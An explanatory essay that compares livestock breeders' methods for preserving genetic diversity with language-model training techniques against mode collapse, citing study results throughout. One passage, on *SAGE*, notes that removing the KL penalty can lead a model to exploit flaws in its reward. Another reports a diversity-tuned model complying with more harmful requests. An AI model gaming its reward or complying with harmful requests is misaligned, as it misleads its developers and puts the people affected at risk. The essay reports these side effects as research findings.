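Genomic selection tends to neglect rare variants. According to *Genomic selection strategies and their potential to maintain rare alleles*, each rare variant explains little of the current variation and is hard to evaluate, so it often disappears by chance. Yet a rare favorable variant has the most room to spread, and its spread at first adds genetic variance. In *Dynamics of long-term genomic selection* (2010), Jannink simulated barley breeding and found that rapid genomic selection raised early gains but lost many favorable variants and plateaued at a low level.

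One remedy is to change the score to

sum over markers of (copies of the favorable variant × estimated effect × weight), with weight = 1 ÷ √p,

where p is the favorable variant's frequency. A variant at 4% gets a weight of 5, and one at 64% a weight of 1.25. A bull with one copy of a 4% variant worth 10 kg of milk therefore gets 50 points for it, while a bull with one copy of a 64% variant worth 30 kg gets 37.5. The breeder accepts less milk in the next generation in order to make the rare variant more common.

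In *Upweighting rare favourable alleles increases long-term genetic gain in genomic selection programs*, Liu, Meuwissen and colleagues (2015) tested a somewhat steeper formula, which gives a variant at 5% about six times the weight of a nearly fixed one. They also tested weights that start even higher and decline until all variants count equally in the last generation. After 40 generations, the steeper formula had raised gain by 11–24% and the declining weights by 17–31%. After 15 generations, the steeper formula had raised gain by 2–7% with one method of estimating marker effects but lowered it by 7–11% with another.

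The benefit was much smaller in the population that Pook and colleagues simulated. A similar formula raised gain by only 1.6% after 50 generations, and the population was up to 1.2% behind the baseline until generation 25. The difference may come from population size. Liu and colleagues kept 5 males and 50 females, an effective size of about 18 by the standard formula, while Pook and colleagues kept 40 males and 100 females, an effective size of about 114. Drift eliminates rare variants much faster in the smaller population, so the weighting can save more of them. Breeders can also use a milder weight. Pook and colleagues tried 1 ÷ p^¼ and got about half of the long-term benefit with almost no early loss of gain.

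### Choosing matings

Breeders usually judge a cross by the average merit expected in its offspring, but the next parents come from the best of those offspring. A more variable family can therefore be more useful than a slightly better one. Suppose the offspring of one cross have breeding values that average +100 g of body weight with a standard deviation of 60 g, while those of another average +90 g with a standard deviation of 90 g. If the breeder can identify the best 5% of each, they average

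100 + 2.06 × 60 = 224 g and 90 + 2.06 × 90 = 275 g.

Breeders can estimate the standard deviation from the parents' DNA. It is larger if a parent has two different variants at many important genes, and larger still if the good variants lie together on the same chromosome.

Some earlier studies found that this method increased gain, but Pook and colleagues found no benefit from three versions of it. Their predictions of variance correlated with the true values at only 0.17, compared with 0.53 for predictions of merit. Adding data from earlier generations raised the correlation for variance to 0.32, which brought gain back to the baseline but not above it. They also kept 8% of males and 20% of females, whereas earlier theory suggests the method works best when breeders keep 5% or fewer.

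An older rule is to avoid mating relatives, which immediately makes the offspring less inbred. It can't save a variant that none of the chosen parents carries, or change the odds that a parent fails to pass on its only copy of a variant. In a small closed population, all the animals eventually become related, so the breeder runs out of unrelated animals to pair.

Viana, da Silva and Lopes (2025), in *Efficiency of Recurrent Genomic Selection in Panmictic Populations*, simulated seven rounds of selection in chickens without matings between siblings. Inbreeding stayed at or below about 0.10, but in one population genetic variance fell by 84–97%. Most of this fall came from separating variants rather than losing them. The population came from a cross in which good variants tended to occur together, and later matings broke up these combinations, reducing variance by 65% even without selection.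 In a population without this starting pattern, variance fell by only 5–31%. Genetic variance can therefore fall sharply while inbreeding stays low, but the example provides little evidence about how many variants mating rules preserve.

Mating rules may do slightly more than postpone inbreeding. When Pook and colleagues excluded the half of possible matings with the highest expected inbreeding, gain over 50 generations rose by 3.4% and inbreeding increased 16% less. One reason is that an inbred parent more often has two identical copies of a gene, so its offspring vary less. In standard theory, parents with an inbreeding level of 0.25 produce a quarter less segregation variance than non-inbred parents. Delaying inbreeding therefore leaves more variation within families for selection to act on.

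### Gene banks

Stored semen and seed can bring back variants that a breed has lost. Oldenbroek and Windig report that the US livestock gene bank holds more than a million samples from over 55,000 animals, and that researchers and breeders have used samples from more than 6,000 of those animals. For each breed, the bank aims to store enough material to rebuild a population with an effective size of 50.

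One project recovered two Holstein male lines that had disappeared from commercial breeding. The researchers used semen from bulls of the 1950s to fertilize eggs from elite modern cows, producing seven bulls and eight heifers. Oldenbroek and Windig report that the bulls' average predicted economic merit was about the same as the breed's. The bulls scored high for fertility, close to average for fat and protein, and below average for udders and body shape.

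This average result depended on the elite mothers. A calf's expected merit is halfway between its parents', so the old bulls were probably about as far below the modern average as the cows were above it. Average bulls are also hard to sell to farmers who can buy semen from the best. The Bullvine reported in 2026 that it could find no formal program for such lines at three of the main US dairy organizations.

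Old material also becomes harder to use as the breed improves. Suppose a breed gains one point of merit a year and a breeder uses semen from a bull 40 points behind today's elite. His calves from elite cows will be about 20 points behind, and two more crosses to elite animals reduce the gap to 10 and then 5. But each cross halves the old bull's share of the genes, from 50% to 25% to 12.5%, so the breeder catches up by discarding most of what came from the gene bank. Breeders can use DNA tests to keep a few known variants through these crosses, and the Y chromosome is not diluted in the male line.

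Jacques, Leroy and colleagues (2023), in *Reintroducing genetic diversity in populations from cryopreserved material*, studied one of the few working breeding programs that have tried to restore diversity from frozen stocks. French breeders of Abondance dairy cattle used semen from a bull born in 1977 whose line had died out. The paper notes that plant breeders turn to old material more often, because animals' longer generations make it harder to close the performance gap between old and current stock.

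Stored material is most useful when breeders change their goals. Oldenbroek and Windig describe a study in which a selection program could choose among old and recent bulls. The old bulls added little merit under the current index. They added more if breeders selected only for production or udder health, and most if they selected only for fertility. *Impact of the use of cryobank samples in a selected cattle breed* reached a similar conclusion by simulation. Seed stocks were useful in the same way after the 1970 corn blight.

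### Outside stock, separate lines and intermediate goals

Crossing with living animals from another population avoids some of the delay, since those animals may be closer to current standards than a bull from the 1950s. From the 1920s, the monk and beekeeper Brother Adam developed the Buckfast bee by combining several subspecies. He often raised 20 or 30 colonies from one mother, which means selecting only 3–5% of queens. According to the honeybee study, such strict selection is hardly sustainable in a closed population.

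Outside stock can also replace the breed it was meant to help. In a small breed, animals with foreign ancestry often have higher merit and are less related to the rest, so optimal contribution selection favors them. Oldenbroek and Windig describe simulations in which breeders prevented this by also limiting foreign ancestry, but genetic gain was at least 12% lower.

Breeders can also divide a population into separate lines, which lose different variants, as closed dog breeds do. Suppose a variant with no effect on the selected trait has a frequency of 10%. In one closed population, it has a 10% chance of eventually becoming fixed and will otherwise disappear. With four isolated lines, the chance that at least one keeps it is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%. Selecting the lines for different goals also preserves variants that are useful for only one goal. Breeders can use this variety only if they maintain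 every line and are willing to cross the lines later.

Breeders can also select for an optimum instead of a maximum, such as a moderate body size. This keeps a trait from reaching a harmful extreme but doesn't preserve more of its variance. In the earlier flock of meat chickens, keeping the heaviest 20% left 84% of the additive variance in the next generation. By the same calculation, keeping the 20% closest to the average weight leaves 80%, because these parents are more alike. Much of the lost variance would return if selection stopped. Breeding flat-faced dogs toward a muzzle length that allows normal breathing would help their health more than it would help preserve variety.

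### Why breeders adopt these measures slowly

Measures that slow early progress are commercially risky, because a company that falls behind may lose its customers long before it benefits from the diversity it preserved. Pook and colleagues estimate that 30 generations of dairy breeding take about 75 years, so a method that pays off after 25 or 30 generations is of little use to a dairy company today. Liu and colleagues add that dairy companies can easily compare their progress with competitors' in published international rankings. They consider rare-variant weighting better suited to pigs and poultry, which have shorter generations and usually belong to closed company populations.

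Some measures limit inbreeding without slowing early genetic gain. Pook and colleagues combined optimal contributions, moderate rare-variant weights, a penalty on relatedness to the top candidates, and mating rules, while keeping somewhat fewer parents than truncation selection did. Genetic gain matched that of truncation selection for the first 20 generations and was 5.1% higher over 50, while inbreeding rose 37% less. A second version, which kept only about a third as many parents as truncation selection, raised gain in the first generation by 31%, and inbreeding still rose 10% less by the end. The only extra resource either version needs is computation.

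Lack of coordination is therefore a large part of the problem, at least in dairy cattle. Optimal contribution selection assumes one planner decides how much to use each bull, but thousands of farmers buy semen from competing companies. Rodríguez-Ramilo and colleagues note that Holstein breeders and insemination companies would have to agree on a common policy. A company that limits sales of its best bull loses income, while the lower inbreeding benefits everyone who keeps the breed, including its competitors' customers. Undark's *From Two Bulls, 9 Million Dairy Cows* points out that farmers struggling to pay their bills may not be thinking about the breed's long-term future.

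Icelandic dairy cattle are an exception because, as Gautason and colleagues describe, they are a closed population in which a committee of farmers and specialists makes the most important selection decisions. This makes optimal contributions much easier to apply. In *Genomic Breeding Programs Realize Larger Benefits by Cooperation*, two simulated cattle programs made more genetic progress with less inbreeding when they evaluated animals jointly and could use each other's bulls.

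A shared selection index can help limit inbreeding without a central planner. The US net merit index already accounts for a bull's relatedness to the breed, yet inbreeding in US Holsteins has kept rising. Pook and colleagues found that relatedness to the top candidates was a more effective criterion than relatedness to the whole population, so a different formula might help, though farmers would still be free to buy the most popular bull.

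## Counterparts to those countermeasures in language models

Most of the breeders' measures have some counterpart in model training. A few use the same mathematics, while others share only the purpose or the name. The coordination problem that slows dairy breeders does not arise within a single language model, because its developer controls how strongly training favors each answer.

### Extra weight on rare good answers

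Breeders who want to save rare favorable variants multiply a variant's estimated effect by 1 ÷ √p, where p is its current frequency. Sinha and colleagues treat rewards in almost the same way, in a method they call inverse probability scaling. They sample a group of answers to one prompt, count how often each outcome occurs, and replace each answer's reward with

reward ÷ p,

where p is the outcome's share of the group. A floor on p limits the weight of very rare outcomes, and the rest of the GRPO algorithm stays the same. An outcome at 4% gets 16 times the weight of one at 64%, compared with 4 times under the breeders' formula.

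Dividing by p cancels the advantage that plain gradient ascent gives to common answers. In the idealized version, an answer's logit changes at the rate

reward − p × (sum of the rewards of all possible answers).

In the earlier example, answers A and B earn 1 and answer C earns 0, with starting shares of 50%, 30% and 20%. The shares now initially change at rates of 0 for A, 0.4 for B and −0.4 for C, so B catches up with A and the model ends with half A and half B. In general, each answer's final share is proportional to its reward.

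This end point can be a problem if mediocre answers get any reward at all. If ten excellent answers each get a reward of 1 and a thousand mediocre ones each get 0.1, the mediocre answers would make up 91% of the output.

GX-Chen and colleagues avoid this with a quality threshold. Their method, mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), does not change the reward of any answer below the threshold. An answer above it gets

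reward of z + β × log(reference probability of z ÷ reference probability of the answer),

where z is the good answer that the reference model finds most likely. At the optimum of KL-penalized training, the reference probabilities cancel and all the good answers become equally likely. Take the earlier case in which the reference model gives good answer A 45% of the time and good answer B 5%. At β = 0.1, B gets a bonus of 0.22, and the optimum changes from 90% A and 10% B to half of each.

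| Method | What drives selection | End point |
|---|---|---|
| Rare-variant weighting | Effect ÷ √(current frequency) | Every favorable variant fixed |
| Inverse probability scaling | Reward ÷ current frequency | Shares proportional to reward |
| MARA | Constant − β × log(reference probability), for good answers only | Equal shares for all good answers |

The weights are the closest mathematical match between the two fields, but the ideal result differs. A breeder can combine favorable variants of many genes in one animal, so the ideal is to fix them all. The probabilities of all answers to a prompt must sum to one, so fixing one answer would eliminate the rest.

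Sinha and colleagues tested their method on HypoSpace, a set of puzzles with a known list of valid answers. The table shows the share of valid answers each model found with the same number of samples. Wrong answers don't count, so random variety does not help.

| Puzzle | GRPO | With inverse probability scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | 16% | 44% |
| 3D structures | 32% | 90% |
| Boolean programs | 10% | 61% |

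The gains are large, but 44% is the best result from 15 combinations of group size and floor. The lowest was 18%, with groups of four. In the earlier grid test, the method kept both outcomes about equally common, but the model came to use only a few of the paths to each.

The results on designing drug molecules are weaker evidence. In one test by Sinha and colleagues, the baseline method found one high-scoring molecule and inverse probability scaling found 1,478. But when GX-Chen and colleagues ran the same baseline on a task of the same name, it found more than 5,000. It found the first 100 after about 1,400 evaluations, and Sinha and colleagues allowed 5,000, so their smaller budget does not explain why the baseline found only one. The two setups probably differed in some other way.

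GX-Chen and colleagues also trained a small chat model, Qwen3-1.7B, on creative requests. With the better version of MARA, the model scored 1.60 on a reward model not used in training, compared with 1.28–1.32 for ordinary reinforcement learning. It gave 4.6 functionally distinct answers, compared with 3.9–4.0. Average distance between embeddings did not improve, and stayed below the starting model's level with every method. On their project page, they say that MARA improves diversity with no loss in quality, which is true of most of the measures but not of embedding distance.

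One possible reason is that MARA equalizes the probabilities of texts rather than ideas. If a model can express a river metaphor in 1,000 acceptable ways and a thief metaphor in 10, and every text is equally probable, about 99% of the answers will use the river metaphor. Inverse probability scaling avoids this only if someone has first decided which texts count as the same outcome. Breeders don't have this problem, because a DNA test identifies the variant.

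### Penalties for similar answers

Skobelev and colleagues measure diversity by the average similarity between two model answers. Apart from a factor of two, this has the same formula as the average relatedness that optimal contribution selection limits, so the earlier example with three bulls also applies to model answers. Suppose two river metaphors each earn a reward of 1 and have a similarity of 0.5, while a thief metaphor earns 0.9 and resembles neither. Under the same cap, the best plan is to use each river metaphor in 37% of answers and the thief metaphor in 26%.

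If a penalty replaces the cap, the corresponding training step subtracts from each answer's reward a multiple of its average similarity to the model's other answers. Published methods use variations on this. One version of GRPO in *Creative Priming* (2026) multiplies an answer's quality score by a diversity score, so an unusual answer with zero quality still gets no reward.

Other methods change which pairs of answers the model learns from. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) samples a pool of answers and pairs a rare, high-scoring one, as the preferred answer, with a common, low-scoring one. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues report 75% more diversity in stories and 46% more in descriptions of invented people, with about the same win rates as standard training. *Diverse, not Short* (2025) implements the method by pairing the most diverse answer from the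 top quarter by quality with the least diverse from the bottom quarter.

The gain did not appear in a later comparison. In *Recovering Diversity Without Losing Alignment*, Samuel, Chang and Iyyer (2026) applied the method to three models and counted the distinct answers to open-ended prompts. The number did not change for one model and fell by 6% and 4% for the other two. They identified rare answers by how improbable their words were, which can favor odd phrasing over new ideas. They also used general prompts, whereas Lanchantin and colleagues report results on specific creative tasks. More fundamentally, the method can choose only among answers the tuned model still gives, just as a cap on relatedness can't bring back a variant that none of the candidates carries.

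Too much emphasis on diversity reduces quality. A method called DDPO gives a training pair more weight if the preferred answer is diverse. *Creative Preference Optimization* (2025) extends it with weights for other aspects of creativity, such as novelty and surprise. When Samuel and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with DDPO, the model gave 6.8 distinct answers, up from 2.6. But its conversation score fell from 7.5 to 5.3 out of 10, and it complied with 30% of harmful requests instead of 4%.

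*DIVE* (2025) found that choosing training answers only for diversity could lower accuracy, probably because this selects low-quality outliers. It therefore removes weak answers first. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) rewards diversity only in answers above a quality threshold. Breeders do something similar when they maximize merit subject to a limit on relatedness, instead of maximizing diversity.

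### Stored base models as gene banks

A developer can copy a stored base model exactly and as often as needed, while a gene bank can run out of a bull's semen. But a stored base model, like an old bull, performs badly by current standards. In *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked the base and tuned versions of Llama 3 for ten answers to each of a set of open-ended requests. The base model gave 8.1 distinct answers with an average reward of 1.3, and the tuned model gave 2.6 with an average reward of 7.6.

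One remedy is to have the base model and the tuned model write together, with a simple rule choosing which one supplies each word. For example, the base model may take over when it is unsure of the next word, since many continuations are then plausible, while the tuned model handles punctuation and words like "and". Changing the threshold for "unsure" shifts the balance between variety and quality. In one study, the best rule achieved a 21.3% joint improvement in diversity and quality over the strongest alternative that also needed no training. Because this figure combines the two, it does not show how much variety returned at the tuned model's level of quality.

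Samuel and colleagues restored variety to the tuned model itself. For each prompt, they sampled 16 answers from the base model and had the tuned model rewrite them in its own style while keeping the topic. They also sampled 16 answers from the tuned model and removed unsafe and weak answers from the combined pool. For training, they paired answers with similar reward scores and marked whichever was less similar to its closest match in the pool as preferred. The table shows the results. Distinct answers are counted by the same benchmark as in their other tests, and conversation is scored out of 10.

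| Model | Distinct answers: base | Tuned | After retraining | Conversation score, before → after | Verifiable instructions followed, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 8.8 | 2.6 | 6.0 | 7.45 → 7.04 | 82% → 81% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 8.2 | 5.6 | 7.4 | 6.92 → 6.96 | 82% → 84% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.8 | 5.2 | 7.4 | 6.48 → 6.59 | 74% → 68% |

The retraining closed 55%, 72% and 62% of the gap between the tuned and base models. Compliance with harmful requests fell slightly in all three. The main drawback was that the Llama model followed verifiable instructions less often.

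The base model's answers alone were not enough to restore diversity. When Samuel and colleagues paired the filtered answers at random, Olmo 3 gave 5.8 distinct answers, close to the 5.6 it started with. Gene banks have the same limitation, because old bulls contribute little unless breeders change what they select for.

The reward scores within a pair could also differ more than "similar" suggests. The method allowed a difference of up to 6 points, and under the usual formula for reward models, an answer that scores 6 points higher would win more than 99% of comparisons. However, the researchers based this limit on the spread of scores, and the scores may not follow the formula.

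New text written by people or models is more like outside breeding stock than a gene bank. The broader examples that raised diversity in Olmo 3's Instruct line worked like outside stock.

### Asking for several answers at once

A user can also get variety back without further training. Zhang and colleagues propose *verbalized sampling*, in which the user asks for, say, five jokes and the probability of each, instead of one joke. They argue that a tuned model gives the most typical joke when asked for one, but something closer to the range it learned in pretraining when asked for a distribution.

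One test of verbalized sampling used poems by Tulu 3, a model with 70 billion parameters. The base model's diversity score was 45%. With ordinary requests, the score fell to 21% after supervised fine-tuning and 11% after direct preference optimization. With verbalized sampling, it stayed near 30% at every stage. After direct preference optimization, ordinary requests therefore kept 24% of the base model's diversity, while verbalized sampling kept 67%.

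People also rated pairs of texts from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), which helps separate the effect of the list from the effect of the probabilities.

| Task | One answer at a time | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all the gain came from asking for a list. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that verbalized sampling did about as well as, or worse than, asking for all the answers. On simple questions with many correct answers and a limit of 100 responses, GPT-4o covered 93% with a plain request and 78% with the original verbalized-sampling prompt. Most of the difference seems to come from where the instruction appeared, since plain wording in the same position as the verbalized-sampling instruction covered 76%.

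In tests by Zhang and colleagues, an AI judge scored the poems about as highly as those from other prompts, although the basic version reduced quality somewhat in smaller models. The extra variety was also useful for math training. The researchers had models write 1,000 competition math problems and trained other models on them. Average accuracy on math benchmarks was 32.8% without this training, 30.6% with problems requested one at a time, 34.3% with plain lists and 36.1% with verbalized sampling.

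A list helps one person who reads all five answers. It does less for variety between people if everyone takes the first one.

Karouzos and colleagues found that suppressing visible reasoning did not generally restore variety, and concluded that the loss is in the model's weights. Zhang and colleagues concluded that tuned models retain much of their diversity. The conclusions are compatible because a model can give a wider range of answers when asked for several than when asked for one, without any change to its weights. Suppressing the reasoning leaves the request for one answer unchanged, and the weights determine which answer the model gives.

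### Annotations that keep the range of topics

Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, try to prevent the loss instead of reversing it. During pretraining, they put a short description before each document, listing details such as its topic, its field and the people in it. The model learns to write a description first and then text that matches it. During fine-tuning, each example contains a prompt, a description and a good answer, but they train the model only on the answer. The way it chooses topics should therefore change little from pretraining, while its writing improves.

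In a test on short stories, a model with 2.5 billion parameters closed about 85% of the diversity gap between standard fine-tuning and the base model. Springer and colleagues also report a better trade-off between diversity and quality than with standard fine-tuning. The remaining gap may exist partly because the same weights produce both the descriptions and the answers, so training on answers can still shift the choice of topics.

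They also found that ordinary prompts for variety, including requests for several stories at once, made tuned models' output more diverse, but still less diverse than that of their base models. Recovery was also incomplete in the Tulu 3 test.

Developers must add the descriptions before pretraining, so they can't apply the method to an existing model. The experiment also covers only supervised fine-tuning, and a later reward could still favor some topics if developers applied it to the descriptions too.

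Breeding has no exact counterpart to this, because breeders choose whole animals and cannot select on some genes while shielding the others. A bull chosen for his excellent milk genes passes on his other genes as well.

### Separate lines and several groups of raters

Breeders preserve different types by keeping separate lines. The counterpart is to tune separate models, or separate parts of one model, on different people's preferences instead of combining everyone's ratings into a single reward. Skobelev and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a standard reward model implicitly combines the preferences of people with different criteria by a *Borda count*, in which an answer scores a point for each alternative it beats.

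An original calculation illustrates how this can suppress a minority taste. Suppose 60% of raters rank a formal answer first, a neutral one second and a playful one last, while the other 40% rank them in reverse. On average, the formal answer beats 1.2 of its two alternatives, the neutral one 1.0 and the playful one 0.8, so the playful answer comes last even though 40% of raters like it best. A reward model fitted to equal numbers of comparisons for each pair would score it about 0.54 below the formal answer. If the reference model gives all three equally often, the optimal policy at β = 0.1 gives the formal answer about 230 times as often as the playful one.

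If developers tuned one model for each group instead, the two models together would still give both answers. Each model could be as narrow as before, like a closed breed. Users would benefit only if they could choose between the models or a system chose well for them.

MoDA, the method in *Forty Shades of Blue*, keeps the equivalent of separate breeding lines inside one model. Training gives the model abstract numbered mode tokens and encourages a different kind of good answer for each number. The method doesn't need groups of raters, so it preserves variety without ensuring that any particular taste survives.

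The evidence for separate lines is mostly indirect. The copies that Dierking and colleagues tuned toward opposite answers diverged. The five Qwen3 models also became more distinct with little loss of accuracy, but their training rewarded difference directly, so this result does not show how much variety separate groups of raters would preserve.

### Human answers as a target

A breeder who selects for an intermediate optimum still makes the animals more alike, whereas a language model developer can aim for a distribution of answers, including how much the answers vary.

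Skobelev and colleagues did this when they fine-tuned four small models on people's survey answers. After about 3,000 examples, the median ratio of model agreement to human agreement was within 10% of 1 for all 12 combinations of model and survey. Training on fewer examples could move a model further from the human level. One model began close to that level, but its ratio rose to 2.2 early in training on one survey.

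A ratio of 1 does not guarantee that the answers are right. If 80% of people choose yes and a model chooses no 80% of the time, the model's answers are exactly as varied as theirs. The researchers therefore also checked how well the two distributions matched.

When a problem has no human distribution to copy, rewards can define the target distribution. *Beyond Mode Collapse* samples a group of answers, assigns each a target share in proportion to its reward, and trains the model toward those shares. On difficult optimization problems, the method reached a quality score of 43.9%, compared with 40.1% for GRPO, and it improved mathematical reasoning by 2.0%. These figures measure solution quality, so they are consistent with better exploration but do not directly show how many different solutions the model kept.

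### Gentler selection and the KL penalty

Breeders who keep more parents make selection gentler and reduce drift. In language models, a heavier KL penalty or a shorter training run corresponds to gentler selection, and sampling more answers per prompt reduces the role of chance. A heavier penalty does not reliably prevent collapse, since the model rewarded for answering 1 or 2 collapsed in nearly every ordinary run, at several penalty weights.

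Unlike keeping more parents, the penalty also pulls the model back toward a fixed earlier version, the reference model, at every step. To imitate this, a breeder would have to cross the herd with its founders in every generation, which would also bring back the founders' poor performance. Juneja and colleagues show that the penalty is equivalent to an *entropy bonus*, a reward for spreading probability widely, plus a reward for answers that are likely under the reference model. The second reward protects quality but also preserves the reference model's bias toward certain answers.

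Some developers therefore weaken or remove the penalty. According to *SAGE* (2026), this can help a model find more kinds of solution, but it often makes training unstable, and the model may exploit flaws in the reward or become less accurate on its first attempt. A lighter penalty can therefore increase variety, unlike stricter selection in breeding, which uses up variance faster.

*The Choice of Divergence* (Li et al., 2026) keeps a penalty but changes its form so that the model keeps training on samples from its initial version. On math and database tasks, this raised both the share of problems solved on the first attempt and the share solved at least once in several attempts. The method resembles breeding a little gene-bank stock into every generation, except that the samples cannot add anything the initial model lacked.

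### Randomness and mutation

*Temperature* is a setting that controls how random a model's choice of each word is. Raising it leaves the model's weights unchanged, so it affects later models only if developers train them on the more varied output. This randomness is therefore different from mutation, to which people often compare it, because a mutation passes to offspring.

Raising the temperature also does little against severe mode collapse. If one word decides between two answers and the model prefers the first by 22,000 to 1, raising the temperature from 1 to 1.4 still leaves a preference of about 1,300 to 1. The higher temperature also makes every other word more random, including those with only one sensible choice. Wang and colleagues describe the resulting trade-off between diversity and quality as steep for a single model. Zhang and colleagues found that temperature worked better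 when combined with verbalized sampling.

An entropy bonus does change the weights. At its optimum, two equally good answers become equally likely, even if one started out much more likely. But it is just as sensitive to small reward differences as the KL penalty, and it does not distinguish good unlikely texts from nonsense. Suppose one good answer has a reward of 1 and a million worthless ones have a reward of 0. With a bonus weight of 0.1, the good answer makes up only about 2% of the output, compared with 99.8% at a weight of 0.05. The range of useful bonus weights can therefore be narrow, and the bonus did not prevent collapse in the earlier grid test.

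The entropy bonus also differs mathematically from mutation. Mutation can create a variant that no animal in the herd carries, but the bonus's effect on an answer shrinks toward zero as the answer's probability does. Smoothing the output probabilities, as described earlier, is a closer match because it adds a small fixed amount to every answer's probability.

*PRISM* (2026) uses randomness more selectively, steering a model toward different kinds of answer instead of disturbing every word. In math and code, this preserved diversity during reinforcement learning and avoided the collapse that followed standard fine-tuning. Here the randomness does influence later versions of the model, because the model trains on the varied samples.

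### Where the comparison has gaps

Mating rules have no good counterpart, because an ordinary tuning run does not pair anything. Model merging comes closest, but in the experiment described earlier, merging lines in every generation destroyed most of their skills. Developers also have no equivalent of choosing a cross by how much its offspring are expected to vary.

The lack of a counterpart to segregation within families is a more serious gap, because no tuning method automatically produces new combinations in every round. Switching word by word between a base model and a tuned one somewhat resembles segregation, since each word comes whole from one model, as a gene variant comes whole from one parent. But the switching mixes the models only in the answer it produces and changes neither model.

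### Table of counterparts

"Mathematics" means that the formulas match at least in part. "Purpose" means that the methods share an aim but work differently. "Words" means that the descriptions match but little else does.

| Breeding measure | Counterpart in language models | Closeness | Evidence on diversity and quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra weight on rare favorable variants | Inverse probability scaling; MARA | Mathematics, with different end points | Valid causal graphs found rose from 16% to 44% at the best setting (Sinha and colleagues); MARA raised reward and distinct answers but not embedding diversity (GX-Chen and colleagues) |
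| Cap or penalty on relatedness | Penalties for similar answers; diversity-aware choice of training pairs | Mathematics for average similarity; purpose for most methods in use | 75% more story diversity at similar win rates (Lanchantin and colleagues); no gain in a later test (Samuel and colleagues) |
| Gene banks | Stored base models | Purpose; copies are exact and cheap | Recovered 55–72% of the lost distinct answers, mostly with small changes in quality (Samuel and colleagues) |
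| Outside stock | Training text from new sources | Purpose | Olmo 3 Instruct rose from 38% to 62% of base diversity, without a separate test of quality |
| Separate lines | Several reward models; models pushed apart; numbered modes | Purpose | Five models went from 1.04 to 1.85 effective styles and lost one point of accuracy |
| Selection for an optimum | Matching a distribution of human answers | Words | Variety came within 10% of the human level after about 3,000 examples (Skobelev and colleagues) |
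| Keeping more parents | Heavier KL penalty, shorter training, more samples per prompt | Purpose | Nearly all ordinary runs collapsed at several penalty weights (GX-Chen and colleagues) |
| New mutation | Temperature; entropy bonus | Words for temperature; purpose for the bonus | Higher temperature adds variety at a steep cost in quality (Wang and colleagues); GRPO collapsed despite an entropy bonus (Sinha and colleagues) |
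| Mating rules | Model merging, loosely | Words | Merging every generation cut accuracy from 0.80 to 0.27 |
| Segregation within families | None | None | None |
| None | KL penalty toward a fixed model at every step | None | Weakening it can widen the range of solutions but often destabilizes training (*SAGE*) |
| None | Asking for several answers at once | None | Kept 67% of base diversity, compared with 24% for single requests, at similar quality (Zhang and colleagues) |
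| None | Training on answers but not on topic descriptions | None | Closed about 85% of the diversity gap in stories, with a better trade-off against quality (Springer and colleagues) |
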